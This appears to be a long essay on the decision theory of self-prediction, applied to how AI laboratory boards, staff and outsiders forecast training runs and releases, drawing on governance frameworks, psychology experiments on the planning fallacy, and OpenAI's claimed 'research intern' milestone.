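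Observers disagree about where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that the skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that they probably came mainly from reinforcement learning aimed at them. If the newsletter is right, the skills were a by-product that nobody chose, and before the run they belonged entirely to the conditional part of a forecast. If the blog post is right, the chance of such skills also depended on the laboratory's decision about what to train for, though the laboratory still would not have chosen how good the model became.

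### Decisions still to come

A laboratory makes many more decisions between ordering a training run and selling the model. Levi allows a decider to predict her own later choices as she would predict a stranger's. But Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis also covers a later act if that act depends probabilistically on a present option.

Next year's release of the new model is such an act. Even if the directors don't regard it as something they are settling this month, they will probably have nothing to release if they vote to wait. So while they are voting on the run they may not have an unconditional credence that they will release the model. They may have conditional ones. Suppose they think that if a system with C exists, there is a 0.5 chance that they will put it on general sale. Then the chance of a sale is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if they order the run and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if they wait. What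 Levi allows them to state changes as they get through their decisions:

| Forecast | While they vote on the run | Once they have ordered it | While they vote on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system with C will exist by 2028 | 0.6 with the run, 0.1 without | 0.6 | Whatever tests of the finished model suggest |
| The laboratory will put it on general sale | 0.3 with the run, 0.05 without | 0.3 | Only what would follow from each vote |

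The 0.5 is lower than one might expect because a model's results can change its developer's plans. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations instead of releasing it generally. One of its main reasons, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was that the model was much better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks. A laboratory that forecasts a release before training is therefore predicting how it will react to test results it hasn't seen. Levi permits a laboratory to forecast its own conduct in this way, as long as it makes the forecast conditional on the training run.

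Few of the later decisions that interest outsiders fall entirely outside the ban, because a decision does so only if it is equally likely whichever way the directors vote now. Renewing the office lease or choosing next year's auditors might qualify. The size of the following run, the price of the next model and its release date almost certainly wouldn't. Hájek regards this spread as an objection to the thesis. If he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food and believes he will choose the same way next Tuesday, the thesis also bars him from having a credence about next Tuesday's choice. The same applies to directors who expect to treat the next large run as they treat this one.

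Defenders can accept the consequence, as Hájek acknowledges, and I think it is a smaller problem than he suggests. If the present vote hardly affects a later decision, the two conditional forecasts are close together and the directors can use either. If the vote matters a great deal, they can give both, and they lack a single number only until they vote. But after ordering the run, the directors of a real laboratory may have to decide every few weeks whether to extend it, change the recipe or move the chips elsewhere. On the strict reading, they again have no unconditional forecast of C until they make each decision.

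The head of training's 0.6 may depend on some of these later choices. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the laboratory will keep paying for the run after ordering it, and a 0.75 chance that a completed run will produce C. If an abandoned run never produces C, the chance of C given the order is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The philosopher Howard Sobel remarked to Rabinowicz that ordinary deliberation is mostly about what to do tomorrow, so the likelihood of carrying out a plan matters to someone choosing it. Rabinowicz answered that supporters of the strong thesis would agree, because they think only the choice itself is unpredictable. The directors can therefore use the 0.8 when they vote, even though it is a forecast of their own later choices.

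People could hardly plan without forecasts of their own choices. Rabinowicz describes a game in which the first player can stop at once, so that both players get 9, or pass the move to the second player. The second player can end the game with nothing for either, or pass the move back. The first player then chooses between nothing for both and 10 for both. Even if he is certain that the second player will pass the move back, he should pass at the start only if he is more than 90 per cent confident that he will then choose the 10. Rabinowicz uses the game to argue against Schick, who thought that game theory could do without these predictions.

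Levi also argued that his thesis rules out choosing a complete plan at the start, such as "order the run, and release the model only if it passes the tests", although theorists often treat such a plan as a single option. The directors can't release the model yet, so this month they can choose only whether to order the run, and they can only predict what they will do with the test results. On his account, a laboratory that announces the whole plan has made one decision and one forecast, unless it also does something now, such as signing a contract, that will limit what it can choose later.

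### Predicting an invention

The 0.6 is also harder to justify if the laboratory must first invent something. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. If we knew today what we will discover only tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a Stone Age story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. By explaining the rim, the hub and the axle, he invents the wheel himself, so nobody can invent it later as he predicted.

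MacIntyre treated people's inability to predict choices they haven't yet made as a source of unpredictability separate from invention, and he noted that observers may be able to predict those choices. He was right to separate them, because the argument about inventions, if it works, applies to outsiders as much as to the directors and still applies after the directors vote. It also casts doubt on the conditional forecast, which Levi's argument does not affect.

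However, MacIntyre applied the argument only to inventions that consist of a radically new concept. A training run that repeats last year's method at ten times the scale may need no new concept, and scaling laws are forecasts of this kind of step. The argument also concerns predictions about how an invention works, while C is only about what the system can do. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads without describing the wheel.

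Suppose instead that the laboratory can reach C only with a training method that nobody has thought of yet. The head of training can't describe the method, so he can't work out what it would achieve. But he can look at how often his team has found the method it needed. If it did so in six of its last ten similar projects, 0.6 is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that it will do so again. I would trust that estimate much less than one for a larger run of a known recipe, because it is hard to say which past projects resemble one whose solution nobody can describe. But this doesn't show that he can't make an estimate.

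MacIntyre's argument is also weaker for trained models than for wheels. Someone who can describe a wheel in enough detail knows roughly what it will do, but developers who know a model's design, training data and training procedure still have to do the training run to find out what the model can do. Part of the argument still holds in the extreme case, because a person who could predict every answer the new model would give could answer in its place, and would in effect already have the model. But the head of training only needs to predict whether the model will finish the project.

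## Whether a laboratory counts as one deliberating agent

So far the example has treated the laboratory as one director with the only vote. Levi and Spohn stated their thesis for a single person, but real laboratories have boards, chief executives, safety committees and many researchers. Hájek notes that we often regard groups as agents, attribute beliefs and even credences to them, and that they deliberate and decide. If the strong thesis holds at all, it should therefore presumably hold for groups, but he finds it especially implausible for them. Some people defend the thesis by comparing a decider to someone looking at the duck-rabbit drawing, who can see a duck or a rabbit but not both at once. They think a person likewise can't see herself as choosing and as an object of prediction at the same time. Hájek answers that people can have credences without attending to them, and that groups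 don't have such experiences at all.

His reply succeeds against defences that depend on what it is like to decide, but Liu and Price's defence depends on who takes responsibility for a decision, and a company can take responsibility.

### When a group has a view of its own

The philosophers List and Pettit have argued that some groups are agents in their own right. Roughly, such a group forms judgments and aims, keeps them consistent and acts on them. Majority voting can't guarantee this consistency. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three vote for a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

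A laboratory's board can face a similar problem. Suppose three directors agree that they should order the large training run if and only if the method will scale and the safeguards will hold.

| | Will the method scale? | Will the safeguards hold? | Order the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

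If the directors vote only on the run, the board waits, even though a majority accepts each reason for going ahead. If they vote on the reasons and let those votes decide, the board orders a run that two of its three members oppose. Pettit pointed out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy doesn't determine which of these a group should do. List and Pettit proved more generally in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent results if it lets members hold any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally and settles every question by the same rule.

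A board that votes on the reasons for a decision, and lets those votes settle it, can hold a view that most of its members reject. This is why Pettit thought such groups had minds of their own. An outsider who predicted the board's decision by asking the three directors whether they favoured the run would then be wrong. But Director B could foresee the board's decision and vote that the method won't scale, although she thinks it will, so that the board waits, as she wants. If directors often vote this way, the outsider will learn more by studying them individually than by treating the board as a single mind.

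### The phone and the umpire

Even if a group is an agent, we still need to know who belongs to it. Liu and Price raise this question using the breakfast guest who is deciding about toast. If a phone in his pocket predicts his order while he is still making up his mind, he seems to have a prediction of his own choice after all. They answer that the phone isn't part of the decider because it has no responsibility for what he decides. Whether the phone is in his pocket or his skull makes no difference.

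Their other example comes from tennis. When a player challenges a line call, the electronic system Hawk-Eye makes the final ruling, and until then the call is unsettled. A spectator could ask a phone assistant how Hawk-Eye will rule, but the answer would only be a forecast, since Hawk-Eye's ruling stands if the two differ. If the organizers instead made the assistant's answer binding, the assistant would be part of the umpiring system.

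Together the examples suggest that a predictor is part of the decider only if it shares authority over the decision and responsibility for it. Liu and Price didn't apply this test to a company's staff, so doing so is an inference from the examples. They do accept that the guest and his phone together could be called an "extended agent", and they agree that the thesis wouldn't hold for it. A whole laboratory, including its forecasters, could be an extended agent too. This may be part of why the thesis seems so implausible for groups, since a company can easily keep a forecast of the board's vote in one office while the board debates in another. Liu and Price can accept this and reply that the board is the decider. Whether they are right about a particular company depends on who makes the final decision there.

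### Who has the last word

OpenAI's published rules separate advice from decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. In 2026 the company described more points at which somebody must decide. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Different people may decide at each of these points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) names the subsidiaries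 responsible for complying with American and European rules, and gives the Irish subsidiary's board oversight of risk in the European Union, but it doesn't name the person or body that orders a training run.

Anthropic disclosed its governance arrangements when it prepared to sell shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from the prospectus that the seven co-founders will together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust doesn't manage daily operations, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The board also has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). These rules specify who chooses the directors but not who approves a training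 run. A trustee who wonders whether Anthropic will start a run is predicting what other people will decide, unless he is considering whether to replace directors because of it.

Published accounts are less clear about who decides at Google DeepMind. The laboratory is part of Google, so executives outside it may make the final decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that developers' policies tend to include commitments on accountability and on halting development. But a policy can include a commitment to halt under certain conditions without specifying who judges whether those conditions hold.

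### Four people and their forecasts

A board's size and voting rules affect how much of a forecast is about the forecaster. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven seats on Anthropic's board in early October, one of them vacant, and notes that the chief executive breaks ties. Suppose a board like this votes on the large training run, and each of its six members independently has a 0.6 chance of voting yes. As before, the chance of capability C by 2028 is 0.6 with the run and 0.1 without it.

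| Forecaster | Chance of the run if they vote yes | Chance of the run if they vote no | Chance of C in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who decides alone | 1 | 0 | 0.60 or 0.10 |
| Chief executive on the board of six | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.56 or 0.27 |
| Another director | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.49 or 0.37 |
| Researcher whom nobody consults | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Because the chief executive can break a 3–3 tie, the run needs two of the other five votes if he votes yes and four if he votes no.

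A chief executive with the final say is predicting his own decision when he forecasts that the run will go ahead, so under the strong thesis he can make only the two conditional forecasts of C. If he had only one vote on the board, he could predict his colleagues' votes as an outsider would.

The same is true of any other director, and the thesis restricts her forecast much less. Her own vote is the only act she can't predict, so she can still tell investors that the chance of C is between 37 and 49 per cent. The real range is probably wider, since she may persuade colleagues during the meeting.

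If each director tells the company secretary how likely each of the other five is to vote yes, and the estimates agree, the secretary can calculate that the board has a 0.68 chance of ordering the run. No director has to predict her own vote. But if the board is an agent, a joint statement before the vote that "we will probably order the run" is the board's prediction of its own choice, even though each signatory could have predicted most of the result.

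A researcher with no vote on a release counts as an outsider only if nobody takes her advice. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), reported that OpenAI had put off a release because of concerns its researchers voiced. Voicing such a concern may change the outcome, so on the strong thesis a researcher deciding whether to do so can forecast the release only by assuming either that she speaks up or that she doesn't. Her position therefore resembles a director's, although she has no authority over the release and decides only what advice to give.

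Knowing about a training run doesn't make someone one of the people who decide on it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside organizations access to model checkpoints, source code and discussions with its engineers. These assessors may learn more about a run than some directors know. But unless the company also lets them decide whether the run continues, their forecasts of that decision are predictions about other people.

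A laboratory's internal forecasting team can predict decisions that the board will make. It can tell the board, for example, that there is a 0.7 chance the board will order a training run. The team's members are predicting themselves only when they forecast what they will recommend, or anything that depends on that recommendation. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI gave a Preparedness team the job of forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the company disbanded that team in July. OpenAI denies that it did.

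This would change if the laboratory let the team's estimates decide whether a run continues, for example by adopting a rule that a run must stop if the team puts the chance of some dangerous capability above 0.1. The team would then be like the assistant whose answer counts as the ruling. The team's estimate of the capability would still be an ordinary forecast based on test results. But a member who predicted that the run would continue would be predicting that she and her colleagues would give an estimate of 0.1 or lower.

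### It will be built anyway

Directors must also forecast what other laboratories will do. Suppose four laboratories could each build a certain system, and for simplicity that a run always succeeds. The directors of each think that each of the other three has a 0.6 chance of ordering a run, independently, so the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. A director at any of the four can therefore fairly say, "It will be built anyway." This is consistent with the strong thesis, because each speaker is predicting other people. Yet if all four laboratories waited, nobody would build the system. The forecasts don't contradict this, because each board is still making a choice that the other three treat as a fact to estimate.

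The forecast also doesn't determine what a board should do. If the system will exist whichever way the directors vote, its existence gives them no reason to prefer either option, much as rain gave the farmer no reason to prefer either of two crops that would benefit from it equally. Suppose a director thinks the system would do 50 units of harm whoever built it, and that apart from this harm, waiting is 4 units better than training. If no other laboratory could build it, waiting would be better by 54. With three rivals, the system has a 0.936 chance of existing even if her laboratory waits. Training raises that chance to 1, which adds 0.064 × 50 = 3.2 units of expected harm, so waiting is better by 7.2.

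So the forecast removes most of her objection to training but doesn't give her a reason to train. She would need a separate reason, such as profit or a belief that her laboratory would build the system more safely. If that reason made training worth 10 more to her, she would train if she had the forecast and otherwise wait.

"Anyway" also assumes that the rivals won't react to what she does, which is doubtful. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Rivals might also become more cautious if she does. If announcing a decision to wait would lower each rival's chance of training from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance that somebody builds the system would fall to 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. Training would then add about 17 units of expected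 harm instead of 3.2.

Hájek's example of a twin is the extreme case. If he believes that his twin, who faces the same decision, will choose whatever he chooses, then under the thesis he can have no credence about the twin's choice or his own. Directors who thought a rival would follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion could say only that it will build the system if they do and wait if they wait.

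The laboratories might instead decide together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing frontier AI development partly through collective action among laboratories. If the four laboratories gave a joint body authority over all their runs, and that body were accountable for the results, it would be the decider by Liu and Price's test. Its members could still say "It will be built anyway" about a fifth laboratory outside the agreement, but if they said it about the four, they would be predicting their own decision.

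## How an observer's forecast differs from the decider's

Even the strong thesis allows an outsider to assign a 0.7 probability to the large training run, but it doesn't address how accurate that figure is likely to be. Psychologists have compared people's forecasts of their own conduct with forecasts made by others, mostly among students and for everyday acts such as finishing an essay or buying a flower for charity.

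### What each side has to go on

The outsider can start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. If the directors approved seven of their last ten large runs, 0.7 is a natural first estimate. He can raise it if the laboratory has just ordered many chips, or lower it if money has become tight.

The director also knows her own record and, as Hájek argued, has better evidence than the outsider because she knows how worried she is about the cost. She can also decide what to do, so on the morning of the vote she may be certain of her choice while the outsider's forecast is still 0.7.

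But evidence helps a forecaster only if she weighs it correctly, and the director may give more weight to her current enthusiasm than to the three runs she turned down. She can also settle only the choice in front of her, whereas most of the experiments concern predictions about later behavior.

### Late theses

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) studied people's tendency to be confident that their own project will go to plan, even though they know most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency in 1979.

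The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. Four still hadn't finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met the date they had given as their best estimate. The interviewer had also asked when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and about half missed that date too.

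A second study suggests that the students were making forecasts, not just naming dates they hoped to meet. The researchers asked 104 students to name tasks they intended to finish within a week. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average, against a prediction of 5.8, and other tasks, such as mending a bicycle, took 9.2 days against 5.0. On average the students were 74 per cent sure that they would meet the dates for their academic tasks, but they met only 37 per cent of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest.

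In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while they made their predictions. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how the work would go, and only 1 per cent were about past problems. In a fourth study, researchers asked students to recall when they usually finished assignments. The students said about a day before the deadline, but still predicted that they would finish the next one much earlier. This optimism disappeared only when the researchers also asked students to imagine the new assignment running into problems like those they had met before. Those students' errors were still as large as the others', but they were as likely to guess too late as too early.

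In the fifth study, 123 students acted as observers. Each received information about one of 41 people who had a computer assignment to do, and predicted when that person would finish. The people doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 days, the observers predicted 8.5, and the work took 6.8. Nearly half the observers mentioned the person's past performance, compared with about 2 per cent of the people predicting for themselves. Yet the observers were no more accurate. Their predictions were off by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the people doing the assignment, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

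The observers knew the date the person had predicted, and their own answers tended to follow it, so the two forecasts were not independent. Still, the observers were too pessimistic by slightly more than the people who made the original predictions were too optimistic. This suggests that an outsider may not do better than a developer simply by distrusting every date the developer gives.

The students' own forecasts were also informative. The correlation between predicted and actual times for the theses was 0.77, where 1 would mean the actual times could be calculated exactly from the predicted ones. Students who said they needed longer generally took longer. Someone who knew how late the group ran could have multiplied every estimate by about 1.6, which would have removed the average error and kept what the students knew about their own progress. But the multiplier was about 1.8 for the tasks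 in the second study and 1.2 for the computer assignment, so a correction learned from one kind of work can be badly wrong for another.

Later researchers have found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a paper on making such predictions more realistic.

### Daffodils, votes and donations

People also misjudge whether they will do something at all. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked whether people think themselves kinder than their peers because they judge others too harshly or themselves too generously. Students predicted what they and their fellow students would do, and the researchers then observed what students did.

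In the best-known experiment, students predicted purchases of daffodils sold for a cancer charity. The journalist Benedict Carey reports that 251 students at Cornell University made their predictions five weeks before the sale. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results, along with those of two similar experiments. The figures in the last row of the table come from Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001).

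| Act | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Giving part of a $5 fee to charity | about half | $1.80 | $1.53 |

In every case, people predicted others' behavior more accurately than their own. The last row is the weakest evidence because only thirteen students made the real choice. That count comes from dividing the $19.89 total in the news release by the average gift of $1.53.

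Observers can also misjudge how likely people are to act in a given way. Dunning describes an experiment in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. Students thought they would be about 90 per cent likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72 per cent of other people to help when alone and 50 per cent in a group. In fact, 50 per cent helped when alone and 23 per cent in a group. The students overestimated other people's helpfulness by more than 20 percentage points in both cases, but they correctly expected people to help much less often in a group. They missed this effect only when predicting their own behaviour.

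In the election experiment, each observer got a few facts about another student, such as how interested that student was in the result. The observers' predictions of whether that student would vote correlated with actual voting almost as strongly (0.48) as students' predictions about themselves (0.51). Helzer and Dunning, in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, likewise found that self-predictions and peer predictions correlated equally well with later results, and that peers were less overoptimistic. Dunning's explanation is that students predicting their own exam marks gave too much weight to the mark they were aiming for, whereas students predicting someone else's relied on that person's past marks.

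Most of these results come from North American students, and the pattern may not hold everywhere. Dunning also describes children at a summer school on Mallorca who predicted how many sweets they would give away. A week later, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave away many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave away about as many as they had predicted.

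### The weight of a present intention

Koehler and Poon proposed in 2006 that people predict their own behaviour from how strongly they intend it now, and adjust too little for whatever might get in the way. In one experiment, they asked people how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's research project. People who heard that their help was crucial, rather than merely useful, reported stronger intentions and rated themselves more likely to take part, but the difference in how many took part was small. A reminder just before the survey opened hardly affected people's predictions but substantially increased the number who took part.

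They found a similar pattern with blood donation. About two weeks before a clinic opened on campus, students predicted whether they would give blood, and only 20 per cent of them donated. Students with stronger intentions were more likely to donate, but not by as much as their predictions implied. In *Great Expectations*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Wudarzewski (2011) reported further experiments consistent with this account.

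Intentions are nonetheless good evidence of what people will do. Prestwich (2015) summarizes an analysis by Sheeran that combined 422 studies and 82,107 people and found that intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, close to the figure for the voters. But some of this correlation may arise because people intend to do what they already do out of habit. Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had altered people's intentions, and found that a medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

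If directors resemble these students, an outsider should not give much weight to how determined they sound about funding a training run to the end. The outsider would learn more by asking whether they have signed the power contract, because such arrangements, like the reminder, make an intention easier to carry out.

### Who knows the decider best

People judge some things about themselves better than observers do. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposes that people are better judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety, while others who know them well are better judges of their visible behaviour, such as assertiveness. Osberg (1986) noted that several reviewers of personality research had recommended paying more attention to people's predictions about themselves, because the reviewers thought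 these might forecast behaviour better than traditional methods.

Direct comparisons give less support to self-prediction. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Matthias Mehl checked people's ratings of their own daily behaviour, and ratings by people close to them, against records of what they did over four days. The two sets of ratings were equally accurate, though which was better varied with the behaviour. *Comparing the accuracy of personality judgements by the self and knowledgeable others* (1996) found that one acquaintance predicted a person's videotaped behaviour slightly better than the person did, and that the combined judgement of two acquaintances was clearly better. Dunning adds that room-mates and parents predict how long students' romances will last better than the students do.

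The director probably knows best how worried she is about the cost, but two colleagues who have sat through her previous votes may predict better than she can whether that worry will make her vote no. An outsider who has never met her must rely on her record.

### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished information about a project itself, such as its plan and the people working on it, from information about how long similar projects took. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Dan Lovallo recalls that he and Kahneman coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view" for these two approaches to forecasting around 1993. Their paper of that year, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Because this inside view ties their forecasts to plans and scenarios, the forecasts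 are too optimistic.

Kahneman's own example was a team he belonged to that set out to write a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, Seymour, knew of similar teams, which had taken seven to ten years when they finished at all. Kahneman's team took eight years. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of this outside forecast "surely a fluke" and said that it shouldn't count as evidence. He defended the outside view on the general grounds that past results from a well-chosen comparison class show roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside forecast is far off.

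Deciders can take the outside view too. Seymour did so as a member of the team, though the students who thought aloud rarely did. A Colby College blog post describes a 2012 experiment in which people who imagined a task from a third-person viewpoint thought of more possible setbacks and were less influenced by their wish to finish quickly.

Planners who take the inside view can badly underestimate the time and money a large engineering project will need. Buehler and colleagues recall that the planners of the Sydney Opera House estimated in 1957 that it would open in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. Britain and France's Channel Tunnel was supposed to cost £4.9 billion, but by 1994 its builders expected to spend at least £10 billion. These are famous failures, so they don't show how often projects overrun. Bent Flyvbjerg's database of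 major projects is better evidence, and Collins, drawing on this work in *The outside view*, reports that planners typically overestimate demand for new railways by 51 per cent.

Forecasters can use such a database to predict how the next project will turn out, a method called reference class forecasting. They take the typical result of comparable past projects as their forecast, and in the simplest version they don't adjust it. Collins says that planners have used the database for Edinburgh's tram line and London's Crossrail railway, but doesn't say how accurate the forecasts were.

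Overruns on public projects also have causes other than an honest inside view. Buehler and colleagues point out that a project's supporters may give low estimates to win political approval, and that some projects depend on new technology that turns out to be much harder than anyone expected. An outside view corrects for all these causes without telling them apart, if similar projects exist. The online essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends the method only for projects broadly similar to earlier ones, and advises people to ignore whatever seems special about their own. That advice is harder to follow for a training run that depends on a method not yet invented, because such a run has no obvious comparison class.

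### Whether the experiments bear on the thesis

Levi and Spohn could accept all of these results. The students had already decided to write their theses and were predicting how the work would go. The daffodil buyers were predicting a choice they would face five weeks later, which Levi allowed. To test the strong thesis as a claim about psychology, researchers would have to ask people how likely they were to take each option while they were still choosing. Even if people answered readily, this wouldn't contradict Levi, who objected only to relying on those answers in the decision.

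The optimism does not support the thesis either, because a biased credence is still a credence. The students who observed other people's assignments also made errors, in the opposite direction, and nobody takes this as a reason to deny that observers have credences.

The experiments weaken the inference that someone with better evidence will make a better forecast. Hájek doesn't strictly need that inference, since he argues that the decider's evidence entitles her to some credence. But a regulator choosing whom to ask does need it. If directors are like the students, the regulator would do best to ask them which way they are leaning and what they know about the project, then adjust their answers for how often their earlier plans came true.

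Joyce claims that a decider may disregard the evidence of her past, but he limits this claim to present acts. The students treated their future conduct in much the same way, consulting their plans and ignoring their record, and most of them were late. A director who predicts that her laboratory will persist for three years because she is resolved today is making the same mistake, and Joyce's argument does not justify it.

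### A forecast that the decider can read

Observers face a limit of their own, which no amount of data would remove. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell imagines a machine that is 99 per cent accurate at predicting what people will do when they haven't seen its prediction. Its new subject, Bob, won't do something if he learns that someone has put the chance of his doing it at 50 per cent or more, but will if the figure is lower. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do once he has seen its answer, and he will do the opposite of whatever it predicts.

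Askell concludes that if people are free to choose as Bob does, nobody can always predict them, even with full information about them and even if they never choose at random. She calls this claim "deliberation limits prediction". It is weaker than Levi's slogan because it implies only that some predictions must fail, but it also covers predictions that other people make. Her argument has the same structure as the proof that no computer program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a person always defies predictions of their choices and receives one, the method that produced it can't always be correct.

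Askell finds it implausible to deny that Bob can defy a prediction when someone else makes it. Joyce's rule against treating the likelihood of an act as a reason for it doesn't help either. Bob enjoys defying predictions, so what others have predicted is a good consideration for him.

This limit applies only when the forecast affects the act, and Askell suspects that it shouldn't worry us much. The researchers can still predict Bob if they know which figure he saw and keep their own prediction to themselves. Even a published forecast can be accurate if the person's reaction is milder than his. For example, the director might hesitate more the more confidently an outsider predicts the training run, so that her chance of ordering it is 0.9 minus half the figure he publishes. Publishing 0.7 would lower the chance to 0.55 and make his forecast wrong, but 0.6 would be accurate, because 0.9 minus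 0.3 is 0.6. An accurate figure always exists unless her reaction jumps at some point, as Bob's does at 50 per cent.

An outsider can also avoid the problem by keeping a forecast from the decider, but a decider can't hide her own forecast from herself. Askell notes that Bob could be both predictor and decider, if he is good at predicting himself but likes to do the opposite of what he predicts. He then can't both predict himself correctly and act as he prefers, although a silent observer could still predict him. She adds that Bob might still predict himself correctly if he can't help forming an accurate prediction between settling on an act and carrying it out, but then he would never manage to do the opposite of what he predicts.

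## How laboratories' and outsiders' forecasts of AI models have turned out

AI developers have given dates for their own future systems, and several of those dates have now passed. A forecast can be wrong, but a developer who misses a target may not have believed anything false, and a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition was never met. Developers rarely say which of these they are making, so scoring their statements depends on the exact wording.

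### An intern by September

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in a livestream that the company wanted an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. In a recap quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he treated these as targets, writing, "We may totally fail at this goal". But Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying on the livestream that "we think it is plausible" the company would have both systems by those dates, which is a forecast. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported a "very specific prediction" from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

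Altman gave a specific date for the intern but called it only plausible, which could mean a probability of anything from 0.2 to 0.7, so no outcome in September could have proved his opinion wrong. The statement was firmer as a target, because he called the two systems the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research and said that they would run on hundreds of thousands of chips. An outsider could reasonably have taken that commitment as evidence that OpenAI would meet the target.

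On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of building an AI intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days.

The definition is easier to meet than the description Pachocki gave the previous October. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he said the near-term aim was to prove that the intern could handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. The September definition doesn't mention proposing experiments, and OpenAI reported that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output of its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor). Someone judging by the October description alone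 might well have declined to say the goal had been met.

Much of OpenAI's evidence was about use. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the research staff used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of their own. These figures show that researchers found the agents useful enough to run, but not that the agents could do an intern's job. OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

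Interventions are compatible with working "under human direction", so they don't refute the claim, but they show how much it depends on that phrase. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade, and Fortune (2026) likewise described the result as a success by the company's own metrics. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This gives the claim a little support, even from an employee, because he was comparing the model with people he might have hired rather than with a definition.

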